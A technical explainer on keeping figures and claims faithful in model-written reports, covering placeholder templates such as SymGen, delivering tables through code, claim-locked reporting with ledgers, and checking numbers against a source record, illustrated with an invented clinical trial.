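For longer prose, the closest evidence is Lee and colleagues' test on 500 writing tasks. Asking for LaTeX, a markup language for documents, lowered quality scores by 4.8 to 15.7 points across five models. The loss fell to 0.5 to 7.0 points when the models wrote the text first and added the markup in a second call. Private reasoning did not reliably help. Another language model judged the quality of the writing, not the accuracy of its figures, so the test provides little evidence on whether strict formats cause wrong numbers.

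For the trial report, the model should therefore compare the unadjusted and adjusted differences, and settle what they mean, before it fills in the conclusion. If it has to do this inside the JSON, the reasoning field should come first:

```json
{
  "reasoning": "The unadjusted difference is 5.9 points. After adjustment for age it is 3.1, and the interval includes zero.",
  "conclusion": "The event rate was lower with treatment, but the difference was uncertain after adjustment for age."
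}
```

Using a second model call to format the answer can introduce errors. Tam and colleagues found that this step occasionally introduced mistakes with Llama 3 8B, and Cheng and colleagues found more numeric errors when a model reformatted finished results. Ordinary code is safer when the values are already in separate fields. In Ray's calendar experiment, code that reformatted answers written without an enforced format preserved their 91.5% accuracy.

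## Inserting numbers by reference instead of generating them

Code can also supply the figures inside a sentence. The model writes a placeholder, which is a reference to a field in the source record, and software replaces it with the stored value. For the trial, the model could write:

```
The event rate was {{ treatment.rate_percent }}% with treatment
and {{ control.rate_percent }}% with control.
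```

The reader sees "The event rate was 14.8% with treatment and 20.7% with control." The model chose the two fields and wrote the words around them but did not have to reproduce any digits.

Placeholders are much older than language models. In earlier systems, people wrote the templates by hand for each kind of data, which took a lot of work and could produce stiff text. *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduced SymGen, a method in which a language model instead writes a new template for every record.

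### How SymGen works

A developer gives the model the data as JSON and asks it to write references to fields instead of their values. Each reference goes in double braces, a notation from the template language Jinja. A parser then replaces each reference with the field's value. The software keeps the link between each value and its field, so a reader can hover over a number to see which field it came from.

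The researchers tried two versions. In the direct version, the model uses references from the start. In the indirect version, it first writes ordinary text and then converts the figures to references in a second call. The indirect version uses about twice as many tokens and was unreliable with GPT-3.5, so they used it only with GPT-4. Another drawback in reports is that if the second call overlooks a number, the digits the model generated stay in the text.

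### Which errors remain

Where the model uses a placeholder, it can't turn 412 patients into 421, because software copies the value. If the model refers to a field that does not exist, the lookup fails and a program can report the problem. Several other errors are still possible:

| Error | What the model writes | What the reader sees |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong field | `{{ control.rate_percent }}% with treatment` | 20.7% with treatment |
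| Wrong verb | `rose by {{ difference_unadjusted.control_minus_treatment_points }} points` | rose by 5.9 points |
| Wrong unit | `{{ difference_unadjusted.control_minus_treatment_points }}% lower` | 5.9% lower |
| Bare number | `{{ treatment.events }} events over 18 months` | 61 events over 18 months |

Scope errors and misleading omissions also survive, since they depend on which results the model picks and what it says about them.

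Models are known to choose the wrong field. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes models, especially smaller ones, confusing columns or overlooking whole rows. Spreadsheet formulas refer to cells much as placeholders refer to fields, and the agents in *FrontierFinance* sometimes linked projections to the wrong time periods.

Software can catch most bare numbers by rejecting any digit outside the braces. This rule would need exceptions for phrases such as "95% interval", and it would miss numbers written as words, such as "one in seven". *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025) instead uses software to verify tagged numbers after the model has written them.

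### Accuracy and fluency

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues checked the references in 20 basketball reports from GPT-3.5 and 20 from GPT-4. Three of the researchers judged whether each reference pointed to the right field for its context, and found that 99.77% of GPT-3.5's references and 99.52% of GPT-4's were correct.

At those rates, about 5% to 9% of reports with 20 figures would have at least one wrong reference, if the errors were independent. The rate for the trial report should be lower, because a basketball record has far more fields to confuse than the trial's output does.

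The researchers also tried adding the links afterwards, by searching the finished text for each value in the data. Only 35% to 46% of those links were correct. Small numbers often repeat in basketball statistics, so a 7 in the text could match several players' points or rebounds. The same search would work much better on the trial record, where all 13 numbers are different.

To see whether placeholders made the writing worse, the researchers used BLEU, a score out of 100 for shared word sequences, to compare the writing with reference texts. The table shows the results when the prompt included worked examples.

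| Task | Model | Ordinary text | Direct SymGen | Indirect SymGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short biographies | GPT-3.5 | 31.0 | 32.4 | not tested |
| | GPT-4 | 32.4 | 36.8 | 37.6 |
| Basketball reports | GPT-3.5 | 12.3 | 9.1 | not tested |
| | GPT-4 | 9.1 | 7.0 | 8.3 |

Placeholders did not lower BLEU scores on the biographies, which came from simple lists of facts, but scores fell on the more complicated basketball data. BLEU is a crude measure of fluency because it penalises good sentences that use different words from the reference.

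Some of the loss came from broken references. Depending on the model and task, up to 4% of outputs contained at least one reference that the parser could not resolve and replaced with "undefined". The paper says that worked examples reduced these errors, but in its tables the errors increased in five of the seven comparisons.

Placeholders should also help when the data contradict what a model has learned. One test of this used obituaries of famous scientists, some based on altered facts. GPT-3.5 answered questions from the finished obituaries. With no worked examples in the prompt, 71.8% of its answers matched the data when the obituaries used placeholders, compared with 69.1% for ordinary text. With two examples, ordinary text was slightly ahead, at 79.3% to 78.6%. These small differences partly reflect missing facts, which also counted as errors.

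### Whether links help readers find mistakes

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues asked 60 people to check basketball reports for errors. Each person checked four reports, two of which showed the source of a number when the reader hovered over it. To create an error, the researchers replaced one reference with another whose value was within two units of the original.

These were wrong-field errors, which placeholders do not prevent. Participants decided 20% faster with the links but were no more likely to find the errors. They also felt 5% more confident in their answers, which is slightly concerning because their accuracy had not improved.

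A more detailed link that shows the calculation behind each figure may work better. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for analyses of website visits. For example, a reader who hovers over "31.3%" sees that it is the difference between the 67.3% of South African mobile visitors who added an item to their cart and the 36% who reached the checkout.

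In two experiments with 90 people each, participants saw claims with these links, with program code or with no explanation. When every claim was correct, people rated the claims as more accurate with links than with no explanation. When some claims were wrong, people rated the wrong ones as less accurate with links than with code or no explanation.

This suggests showing the formula, the counts and the group's name in the trial, not just a highlighted cell. The evidence is encouraging but limited, because it concerns people's ratings of accuracy and some of the researchers work for the company Adaptive Machines.

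### A test on a newer model

Lehmann and Werthebach (2026), in *Generating Diverse and Verified Synthetic Clinical Notes with Labels by Construction*, used Gemini 3.7 Flash to create 1,150 fictional German hospital discharge letters for testing software that removes personal details from medical records. The model received a patient profile with names, dates and other personal details hidden, and wrote a letter with placeholders for those details. Code then filled in the values.

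In 40 letters (3.48%), the model wrote an invalid or broken placeholder. The finished dataset has about 34 personal details per letter, so if each faulty letter had one bad placeholder, about one placeholder in 1,000 would be bad. Software caught these letters before they entered the dataset.

Bare values were a bigger problem. A second model found 88 personal details outside the placeholders, spread over 75 letters, and 47 of the details were ages. Most of the invented ages were in letters for which the profile supplied no age placeholder, evidently because the model had no approved way to include an age. A model could likewise invent a follow-up time for the trial report if it had no placeholder for one.

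The researchers also repeated 100 letters without placeholders, giving the model the full profile and asking it to label the personal details itself. The share of letters flagged for unlabelled details rose from 9% to 21%. This is good evidence that placeholders keep values where software can track them, but the researchers did not measure whether the model chose the right field or described a result correctly.

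### Units, rounding and missing values

A placeholder inserts exactly what the record contains, which can look odd in a sentence. If one rate is stored as 15 and another as 20.7, the report will show them with different numbers of decimal places. A sentence written for several events will read "1 events" if a record has only one. Other languages can add complications such as grammatical case. Lehmann and Werthebach had to tell the model the case of each hidden value so that the German sentences would fit around it.

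Jinja can round numbers and choose between singular and plural, but the model would then have to write that logic correctly every time. It is simpler to have code prepare the wording in advance:

```json
"difference_unadjusted": {
  "control_minus_treatment_points": 5.9,
  "display": "5.9 percentage points",
  "direction": "lower with treatment"
}
```

The model can then write:

```
The event rate was {{ difference_unadjusted.display }}
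{{ difference_unadjusted.direction }}.
```

When code inserts the unit and verb along with the digits, the model no longer chooses any of them. Code sets the direction from the sign of the difference, so "lower" changes to "higher" if a later trial finds the opposite result. The model can still refer to the unadjusted difference when it should have used the adjusted one.

When a referenced field is missing, report software should stop with an error and never supply a default value. SymGen shows the word "undefined", which a reader would at least notice. Jinja normally prints nothing, so a reference to a missing follow-up time would produce "a median follow-up of months".

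A derived figure needs either a stored value or a formula in the template. SymGen allows formulas, and Torroba Hennigen and colleagues tested them on 200 school-level word problems that included very large numbers. GPT-4 solved 64.0% by reasoning in prose, 75.0% with formulas in the template and 79.5% by writing a program. Many of the template failures were sensible but incorrect attempts to express the problem in Jinja.

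A formula can also use the wrong inputs, such as the trial's rounded rates instead of its counts. A placeholder for the precomputed field avoids both problems.

### Sending tables past the model

A table needs few or no sentences, so software can deliver it without the model writing any of it. *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents* (Hoang, 2026) measured the effect of this in a working travel chatbot that searches for flights. Hoang saved real search results and ran 50 queries under each of four conditions, for 200 trials.

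In three conditions, the model received the list of flights and had to write it out as Markdown, as a JSON block, or as JSON that followed a schema set through the model provider's schema option. In the fourth, software sent the flights straight to the user's screen as structured data, alongside the model's text.

The three formats that the model wrote had average field fidelities of 0.87 to 0.89, so 11% to 13% of the table cells were wrong or missing. The errors included wrong times, shortened names and missing rows, and the user got no warning about them. Using a schema did not noticeably improve the average.

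Only the schema option handled the largest lists, at 1.5 times the latency. With the other formats, tables silently lost rows and a data stream broke off.

Sending the data directly from the search tool to the screen gave 100% fidelity because the model never rewrote the values. It also had 3.8 times lower latency than Markdown. However, this method only guarantees that users see what the tool returned, so an outdated price would have appeared unchanged. The model also received a fixed instruction to present the flights instead of the user's original question, so the study did not test whether it could choose the right flights.

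Hoang tested that in a follow-up, *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* (2026), using conversations with requests such as "only afternoon departures". In one design, the model read the whole table, filtered it and wrote out the result. In the other, the model turned the request into filter settings, and code applied them and delivered the rows. An answer counted as correct only if it had the right number of rows and every field matched.

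Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 92.3% of 339 requests correctly with the design that used code and 45.7% when it wrote the tables itself. In a separate test, Hoang varied only the length of the table, and each percentage from that test comes from 18 runs.

| Rows given | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model filters and writes the table | 83% | 72% | 44% | 39% | 6% |
| Code filters and delivers the table | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

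These scores make the model's tables look worse than they were, because one missing row counted as a complete failure. With partial credit, the scores across the 339 requests are closer, at 98.2% against 82.7%. Hoang also examined 99 failures from a related test of table size. In 96 of them, nearly every value shown was real, but the table contained the wrong set of rows. In one case, the model showed 55 of 74 flights and then filtered that shortened table to answer the user's next question.

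The results therefore combine filtering errors with copying errors, so they do not measure how often a model would miscopy a finished table. Stronger models also handled longer tables. Gemini 2.5 Pro made no errors with up to 25 rows and was right half the time with 198. The best models of late 2026 can probably handle more, but code works the same way at any length, and the model does not have to generate the rows token by token. Responses took an average of 4.9 seconds with code and 31.7 seconds without it.

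Of the 26 failures in the design that used code, 22 came from wrong filter settings. Users saw real flights that did not match their request, an error similar to a placeholder that points to the wrong field. Hoang works for AwardWise, which runs the travel agent. The same filtering code produced both the correct answers for the test and the winning design's results, but Hoang checked the expected number of rows by hand, which makes a serious scoring error less likely.

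For the trial, code could print a table of both groups' counts, rates and differences without a model. Code alone could not write the conclusion, because someone still has to decide how to describe the two differences.

### What the model needs to see

A developer can stop a model from typing the figures by hiding them, as Lehmann and Werthebach did with the patients' details. But a model given only field names can't reliably describe 5.9 as large or small, or report that the adjusted interval includes zero. Choosing the right words usually requires the values, so hiding them makes sense only if the record already contains the interpretation.

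Keeping data out of the prompt can also make a model overlook it. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) tested agents that ran a chemistry simulator and answered multiple-choice questions. The simulator's reports could exceed 800,000 characters. Some agents received the report in the prompt, cut to a fixed length, while others received a table of contents and chose which parts to open. Both groups computed the correct value about equally often, but the agents with the table of contents gave it as their answer less often.

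The trial record is short enough that the model can read all 13 numbers and still use placeholders when it writes. *Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs* (2025) compared copying data into a prompt with letting a model look it up by reference. Copying was generally less accurate, but it was faster and cheaper for networks with fewer than 100 points.

Placeholders also make some phrases harder to use. A writer might prefer "about one in seven treated patients" to "14.8%", but the model can use that phrase only if someone has added it to the record or allowed the model to write it freely. The notation also made older models' answers worse. When Torroba Hennigen and colleagues asked 32 questions about companies' finances, GPT-3.5's acceptable answers fell from 30 to 21 with direct placeholders and no worked examples, while GPT-4's fell only from 30 to 28.

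Teams that produce the same report every month can use a less flexible method. Lango and Dušek (2025), in *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch*, had language models write and test a Python program that turns facts into sentences. The finished program runs without a model and is a deterministic renderer, meaning that it words the same data the same way every time.

Six language specialists checked 100 texts generated by a program that GPT-4.1 wrote. They found no invented facts, but 6% of the texts left something out and 19% had awkward or ungrammatical wording. An automated check of the full test set found unsupported facts in 2.9% of texts. Some of the programs also failed when dates came in a new format.

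Faults like these are easier to fix in a program than in a model. Two software engineers corrected every omission they were given, nearly all in under five minutes each. But a program can only report the facts it receives. In the hybrid template that Fan and colleagues tested, code writes the sentences but a model still picks the values, so a report could include the 5.9-point difference but omit the adjusted one.

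## Fixing the claims before the model writes

Placeholders and templates protect the digits in a report. To prevent misleading omissions and exaggerated conclusions, a developer also has to control which findings appear and how strongly they are worded.

Models seem to be worse at avoiding unsupported claims than at reporting numbers accurately. Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, told three models to summarise 200 clinical trials using only structured registry records. An annotator scored a sample of 51 from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). The average was 2.29 for numerical accuracy but only 1.55 for avoiding unsupported claims. This is weak evidence because one person did all the scoring, but the task is very close to writing up the invented trial.

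Even a one-sentence paraphrase can change how certain a finding sounds. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five models to paraphrase scientific findings and used another model to judge whether the certainty had changed. The judge found a change in 37.5% to 64.0% of paraphrases, depending on the model. Across this task and a second one, in which the models rewrote findings as news, three of the five raised the certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. Telling the models to keep the meaning, add nothing and preserve the certainty reduced the average share of paraphrases with changed certainty from 50.6% to 40.1%. Increases and decreases were then about equally common, so the instructions removed most of the bias towards greater certainty, although most of the errors remained.

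Claims can also become too broad. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) found that the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in model-written summaries as in human-written ones. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examined reports from seven AI research systems. For every system and dataset, a judging model rated at least 22% of the conclusions as materially stronger or broader than the cited documents supported. Those systems had to reconcile many long documents, so a model working from one short record should do better.

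Fan and colleagues propose claim-locked reporting, which takes both decisions away from the model. Before the model writes, software draws up a claim ledger that fixes the evidence, numbers, direction and strength of wording for each permitted claim.

### From the record to the ledger

The brain-imaging study illustrates how a ledger works. It compared the connections between 246 brain regions in 428 people, 248 of them obese. The main analysis found group differences in 10,041 of the 30,135 pairs of regions, or one in three. After adjustment for body mass index (BMI), the number fell to 8.

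Since BMI also defined the groups, the adjusted analysis tests only whether the group label explains anything beyond BMI. The drop to 8 therefore does not show that body weight is unrelated to brain connectivity.

In claim-locked reporting, five components turn such a record into a report. One of them, the claim builder, writes the ledger entries, and it creates a claim only if every required field points to a result in the record. A claim that the study demonstrates a causal mechanism enters the ledger only if the record explicitly supports it. In the imaging case, the builder puts 10,041, 8 and the 99.9% drop between them in a single claim, so the report can't include 10,041 without 8.

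The risk auditor then checks each claim against a fixed list of hazards, without changing the claim. For brain imaging, the list includes circular analyses and head movement in the scanner, which can create false patterns. Here the auditor tags the claim for circularity between the group label and BMI.

Based on the tags, the policy controller can lower the permitted strength of a claim or ban the claim, but it cannot raise the strength. It limits the imaging claim to cautious language and forbids phrases such as "independent obesity effect".

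Finally, a deterministic renderer prints the numbers, tables and direction labels from the ledger, and a language model writes short connecting paragraphs. If the model's output is malformed or lacks a required section, the software stops instead of producing a partial report.

A ledger entry for the invented trial might look like this:

```json
{
  "claim_id": "event_rate_difference_01",
  "source": ["difference_unadjusted", "difference_age_adjusted"],
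  "numbers": {
    "unadjusted_points": 5.9,
    "unadjusted_interval_95": [0.7, 11.2],
    "adjusted_points": 3.1,
    "adjusted_interval_95": [-2.0, 8.2]
  },
  "direction": "lower with treatment; uncertain after adjustment for age",
  "risk_tags": ["weakened_by_adjustment"],
  "allowed_strength": "cautious",
  "forbidden_language": ["independently of age", "treatment cut", "proves"]
}
```

The rule behind the tag could be simple. If the unadjusted interval excludes zero and the adjusted interval includes it, the rule would keep both results in one claim and lower the claim's strength to cautious. The renderer would then print both differences with their intervals, which prevents the scope error and the misleading omission in that part of the report.

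The connecting text is less secure, because a sentence like "Patients of every age clearly benefited" contains no number and none of the forbidden phrases. The model also receives the list of forbidden phrases only as an instruction, and in the experiments by Belem and colleagues, instructions helped only partly.

### Twenty imaging reports per method

Fan and colleagues compared claim-locked reporting with six other methods. They ran each method five times on every combination of two datasets and two models (Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), which gave 20 reports per method. In the second dataset, which was public and covered 712 adults, the number of connections that differed between the groups fell from 550 to zero after adjustment for BMI.

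The most important comparison is with the hybrid template. Code writes the figures in both methods, but only claim-locked reporting also fixes which findings those figures come from.

Reproducibility measures how much the numbers overlap in reports written from the same record. It is the count of numbers that appear in both of two reports, divided by the count of distinct numbers that appear in either. If one report on the trial gave 14.8, 20.7 and 5.9, and another gave 14.8, 20.7 and 3.1, they would share two of four distinct numbers, or 50%.

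In the table, a strong sentence is one that contains a word such as "robust" or "conclusive" and no hedge. A flagged number is one that a program could not match to the evidence.

| Method | Reproducibility | Strong sentences per report | Flagged numbers per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 32.3% | 2.95 | 0.55 |
| Instructions to be faithful | 26.0% | 1.95 | 0.55 |
| Schema | 22.0% | 1.85 | 0.35 |
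| Evidence in labelled blocks that the model must cite | 24.1% | 1.50 | 0.20 |
| Second pass that checks and rewrites the report | 15.2% | 2.75 | 0.90 |
| Hybrid template | 61.1% | 2.25 | 0.00 |
| Claim-locked reporting | 98.5% | 0.75 | 0.00 |

The schema did not make the choice of numbers any more consistent. The second pass scored lowest, which Fan and colleagues attribute to the rewrite adding new content to a draft that already varied. Two accurate reports can select different findings, so a low score does not prove error. But someone who reads only one report can't know what the other would have included.

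Claim-locked reporting scored 37.4 percentage points higher than the hybrid template (95% interval 15.1 to 59.7). The advantage is clear, but its size is very uncertain. On the public dataset alone, the gap was similar, with 98.0% for claim-locked reporting and 62.0% for the template.

Four reviewers who did not know which method had produced each text also counted violations in matching excerpts. On average, they found 2.55 overly strong statements per report in free text, 1.85 with the hybrid template and 0.60 with locked claims. For unsupported content, the averages were 1.65, 2.33 and 0.53. The template had more unsupported content than free text, even though none of its numbers were flagged.

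### Reversed directions in trial reports

The other experiment used Evidence Inference 2.0, a dataset that DeYoung, Lehman and colleagues (2020) built from published clinical trials. Doctors recorded whether each treatment had significantly increased or decreased an outcome, or made no significant difference. Fan and colleagues took 200 records, 112 with an increase and 88 with a decrease, and generated 800 short reports with each method.

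Reproducibility was 100% for locked claims, 90.0% for the schema and 79.5% for the hybrid template, so the schema did better than the template this time. These reports contained few numbers, so there was less to vary. A team that writes one-paragraph summaries would therefore gain less stability from a ledger than one that writes long reports.

For the more useful result, a reviewer read 120 reports per method, based on 30 of the trials, and judged whether each report kept the correct direction, reversed it or left it unclear.

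| Method | Kept | Reversed | Unclear | Reversed, as a share of clear reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 103 | 14 | 3 | 12.0% |
| Instructions to be faithful | 102 | 10 | 8 | 8.9% |
| Schema | 103 | 13 | 4 | 11.2% |
| Labelled evidence blocks | 102 | 6 | 12 | 5.6% |
| Second pass | 98 | 11 | 11 | 10.1% |
| Hybrid template | 102 | 17 | 1 | 14.3% |
| Claim-locked reporting | 116 | 0 | 4 | 0.0% |

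The labelled evidence blocks look like the best alternative only because the percentages exclude unclear reports. If unclear reports count as failures, the blocks and the hybrid template each failed 18 times out of 120, compared with four times for locked claims.

The ledger took its direction from the dataset's own label, and the reviewer scored the reports against the same label. The zero therefore shows that the reports kept the correct direction, which is valuable when the other methods lost it in 6 to 17 reports. It does not show that the system can work out the direction from a trial, and a wrong label would have gone straight into the report. Even labels written by doctors can be wrong. When DeYoung and colleagues had other doctors check the answers, 94.0% were correct at one stage of the annotation and 90.0% at another. Fan and colleagues reduced this risk by using only records on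 which the annotators agreed.

On unsupported numbers, claim-locked reporting at first appeared to do worse than the template, with 0.23 flags per report against 0.11. Fan and colleagues then inspected the flags from three of the methods by hand:

| Method | Flags in 800 reports | Parsing mistakes | Harmless mismatches | Invented results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 213 | 17 | 149 | 47 |
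| Hybrid template | 89 | 14 | 55 | 20 |
| Claim-locked reporting | 181 | 1 | 180 | 0 |

The harmless mismatches mostly involved background details or numbers from outside the passage the program had searched. Counting only invented results reverses the order. They appeared in none of the reports with locked claims, 2.5% of those using the template, and 5.9% of those in free text.

This is a reasonable correction, because an invented result does much more harm than a stray detail. But the reversal depends on how the researchers sorted the flags, and they do not mention hiding the method names while sorting. The program also accepted any number within 5% of one in the evidence, so it would not have flagged 421 patients in place of 412. The true error rate for free text could therefore be higher than 5.9%.

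### Which components matter, and what they cost

Fan and colleagues also switched on the components one at a time. The table shows the results for the imaging reports, with the hybrid template for comparison.

| Configuration | Reproducibility | Strong sentences per report |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid template | 61.1% | 2.25 |
| Claim builder only | 85.0% | 1.60 |
| Claim builder and renderer | 98.0% | 1.40 |
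| All components | 98.5% | 0.75 |

With only the claim builder, the model still wrote every figure itself, but its reports were much more consistent than those from the template, where code inserted the figures. Choosing the findings in advance evidently matters more for consistency than printing them with code. The risk auditor and policy controller barely improved reproducibility but nearly halved the number of strong sentences.

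In the trial task, the claim builder alone reached 90.3%, and adding the renderer raised this to 100%. Strong sentences were very rare with every method, so the experiment provides little evidence about the auditor and controller.

Locked reports also took the fewest tokens and the least time to write. With DeepSeek, a locked imaging report took 12,482 input tokens, 4,209 output tokens and a median of 77 seconds. Free text took 20,603 input tokens, 5,432 output tokens and 112 seconds, and the second pass raised the time to 295 seconds.

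These figures exclude the work of designing the ledger and its rules. In the imaging task, a model also helped rate how well the published literature supported certain claims, and this rating set the initial limit on their strength. A model therefore still influenced the wording, but the rating was the same for every report and a person could have checked it.

### Consistent reports can be consistently wrong

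Much of the reproducibility is built into the design, because code that prints the same ledger twice will print the same numbers. Fan and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that a report can be reproducibly incorrect. If the claim builder subtracted the groups in the wrong order, every report on the trial would present the benefit as harm.

Models can be just as consistent in their mistakes without a ledger. Riasat (2026), in *When Stability Fails*, gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a finished table of gene statistics and ran each prompt ten times. Asked to pick the top 20 genes from a set of borderline results, each model returned the same list every time. Gemini's list matched the reference exactly, GPT-5.2's overlapped with it by 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Claude's did not overlap at all. In another test, Claude invented 20 gene names in every run, so it may not have read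 the table properly. The study used only one dataset, but that is enough to show that consistency across runs is a poor test of accuracy.

A statistician can check a ledger once, before the model writes any reports, and that advantage matters more than the 98.5%.

The human audits were also not fully independent, because the auditors were authors of the paper and trained members of the research team. They were not told which method had produced each text, but they may have recognised the locked reports by their style. A second reviewer agreed with the direction labels on 49 of 50 reports, so simple misreading is unlikely to explain the results. Automatic scores can't settle the question, since one measure of faithfulness ranks the locked reports last and another ranks them first.

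How well the method works in other fields depends on who writes the rules, because the auditor can't catch a hazard that nobody has listed. Each field needs its own types of claim, list of valid names, risk tags and forbidden wording. Rules about brain regions and head movement would be useless for the trial, which might need rules about early stopping, missing patients or multiple outcomes.

### Trials that find no clear difference

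The trial experiment left out every result with no significant difference, because these results have no direction for a report to reverse. This is a serious gap, since they are the largest group in the dataset, making up 5,623 of its 12,616 questions.

Human authors often mislead in the claims they make about their results. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) cites audits of trials that failed to confirm their hypothesis. Depending on the field, 47% to 71% of the abstracts contained spin, meaning a distorted presentation of the results, such as leaving out the outcome that failed or using causal language that the statistics do not justify. Models learn from published abstracts, so they could easily pick up the same habits.

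Fan and colleagues say that the ledger needs a neutral state for these results, one that forbids any suggestion that the treatment works. One neutral state may not be enough. *Two Kinds of Nothing* (2026) separates null results that rule out any effect large enough to matter from those too imprecise to do so. An analyst can tell them apart by choosing the smallest effect that would matter and checking whether the interval includes effects of that size.

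Suppose 3 points is the smallest difference that would matter to patients in the trial. The adjusted interval runs from −2.0 to 8.2. It includes benefits well above 3 points, so it doesn't support the claim that the treatment makes no difference. It does exclude a harm that matters, because the treatment could be worse by at most 2.0 points. An interval from −0.5 to 0.7 in a larger trial would support the claim that any difference was too small to matter.

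A ledger could store these as separate states, such as "inconclusive" and "no important difference", and code could assign them. The analyst would still have to choose the 3 points, preferably before seeing the results.

### What the model can no longer contribute

A claim builder finds only the kinds of claim it has been programmed to find. If most of the trial's benefit came from one hospital, a model with the full record might mention this without being asked. A ledger with no rule for differences between hospitals would omit it from every report, and the reproducibility score would still be perfect because the omission would be consistent.

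Code can cover more possible findings by searching for many patterns and ranking them. *Behavioral Intelligence Platforms*, by Patra and Vadgave (2026) of the analytics company Journium, describes such a system for data on how people use software. The system scores each finding for statistical significance, size, share of users affected, usefulness and novelty, and a language model then describes the results. The paper includes worked examples but no test of a deployed system, and Patra and Vadgave concede that there is no correct answer to what makes a finding interesting.

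A ranking like this can also reintroduce the bias that the ledger is meant to remove. In the trial, the unadjusted difference is larger and more significant than the adjusted one, so a score that rewards size and significance would rank the unadjusted 5.9 points first. If the report had room for only one finding, it would always include the misleading one.

Locking the claims also prevents a capable model from correcting them. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to revise paragraphs from published computer science papers to address a reviewer's likely concerns. Two PhD students compared 58 of the original claims with the full papers. The model had changed 48 of them, and the students agreed that 28 of the changes were warranted and 10 were unnecessary. They also agreed that 20 of the 28 warranted changes were to claims that the paper contradicted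 or that were overstated.

A model allowed to write only the connecting text cannot correct an overstated claim. A sensible compromise would be for a model to criticise the ledger and suggest missing findings before an analyst locks it. This would keep the model's suggestions without letting them vary from report to report, though Fan and colleagues did not test it.

The same study shows that some newer models have the opposite fault. When GPT-6 Astra wrote from a sheet of facts and results, much like a source record, it added at least one unsupported qualification to every discussion paragraph. The two students checked 60 such qualifications from three models in the revised papers, and both considered 36 redundant and 16 warranted.

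Claim-locked reporting offers little protection against understated claims, because the policy controller can lower the strength of a claim but not raise it. A cautious model could write that the trial "provides no evidence of any difference between the groups", which would satisfy the limit in the ledger but would be wrong, because the unadjusted interval excludes zero. For such a model, the ledger should set a minimum strength as well as a maximum.

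## Checking numbers after the text is written

Most reports have no ledger, and even a locked report contains connecting sentences that a model wrote freely. A checking program can compare the finished text with the source record and catch wrong figures before anyone reads them. How many it catches depends largely on how it matches each number to a field in the record.

### From a sentence to a verdict

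Suppose a model writes that "20.7% of treated patients had an event" in the invented trial. A program needs five steps to check this claim properly.

A checking program first extracts the numbers from the text. A search for digits finds 20.7 but misses "one in five", and it also picks up numbers that are not results, such as the 95 in "95% interval". A poorly written program can also read the dash in "0.7–11.2 points" as a minus sign and extract −11.2.

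The program then normalises each number by converting it to the unit and scale of the record. For example, "0.207", "20.7%" and "207 per 1,000" express the same rate. The program must keep percentages and percentage points separate, or it will wrongly match "5.9% lower" to the 5.9-point difference.

The third step links the number to a field. Here "treated" indicates the treatment group and "had an event" indicates the event rate, so the right field is the treatment group's `rate_percent`, which holds 14.8. The program then compares 20.7 with 14.8 and finds that they differ by more than the stated tolerance. Depending on the result of the comparison, the last step is to accept the number, flag it for a reviewer, repair it or block the report.

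A simpler checker skips the linking and checks only whether the number occurs somewhere in the record. The sentence passes because 20.7 is in the record as the control group's rate. The table compares the two kinds of checker on six sentences.

| Sentence | Does the number occur in the record? | Does it match the linked field? |
|---|---|---|
| "20.7% of treated patients had an event." | Yes | No, the field holds 14.8 |
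| "Events occurred in 61 of 421 treated patients." | 61 does, 421 does not | 61 does, 421 does not |
| "The event rate was 28.6% lower with treatment." | No, which is a false alarm | Yes, if the record stores the relative reduction |
| "The event rate was 5.9 percentage points higher with treatment." | Yes | Yes, unless the checker also compares direction |
| "Independently of age, treatment lowers the event rate by 5.9 percentage points." | Yes | Yes, unless the checker takes "independently of age" into account |
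| "One in five treated patients had an event." | The search finds no digits | The search finds no digits |

The simpler test gets weaker as the record grows. If a record held 200 different rates between 0 and 100, each with one decimal place, it would contain about a fifth of all possible rates, so an invented rate would have a fair chance of passing.

Linking helps only if the program chooses the field from the words around the number. If it chooses the field whose value is closest to the number, it will link 20.7 to the control rate and report a perfect match, even if the words describe a different field.

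### How close is close enough

A tolerance must allow legitimate rounding but not wrong digits. The next table shows which figures four possible rules would accept, assuming the text gives rates to at most one decimal place.

| Rule | Accepted for a stored rate of 14.8% | Accepted for 412 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Same value | 14.8 | 412 |
| Within 0.5% of the stored value | 14.8 | 410 to 414 |
| Within 5% of the stored value | 14.1 to 15.5 | 392 to 432 |
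| Equal to the stored value after rounding it to the decimals used in the text | 14.8 or 15 | 412 |

Fan and colleagues' program used the 5% rule, which is much too loose for counts. The last rule suits most statistical reports, because it accepts "15%" but rejects 14.9%. *VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026), a system for checking financial answers, allows an error of up to half a unit in the last place given in a company's filing, or 0.05 percentage points for a percentage with one decimal place. This also catches wrong digits, but it would reject a correctly rounded "15%".

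No single absolute tolerance works for every field. A margin of 0.05 is strict for an event rate, but for the trial's p-value of 0.026 it would allow anything up to 0.076, including values that most readers would call non-significant.

### Proof-Carrying Numbers

*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, a protocol that Aivin Solatorio of the World Bank published in 2025, leaves the linking to the model. The model still types the digits itself, unlike in SymGen, but it wraps each number in a tag that names the claim the number is supposed to express:

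```
<claim id="treatment_rate">14.8</claim>% of treated patients had an event.
```

A claim is a tuple, or ordered list, of seven items:

c = ⟨claim_id, indicator, entity, time, v\*, u, m⟩

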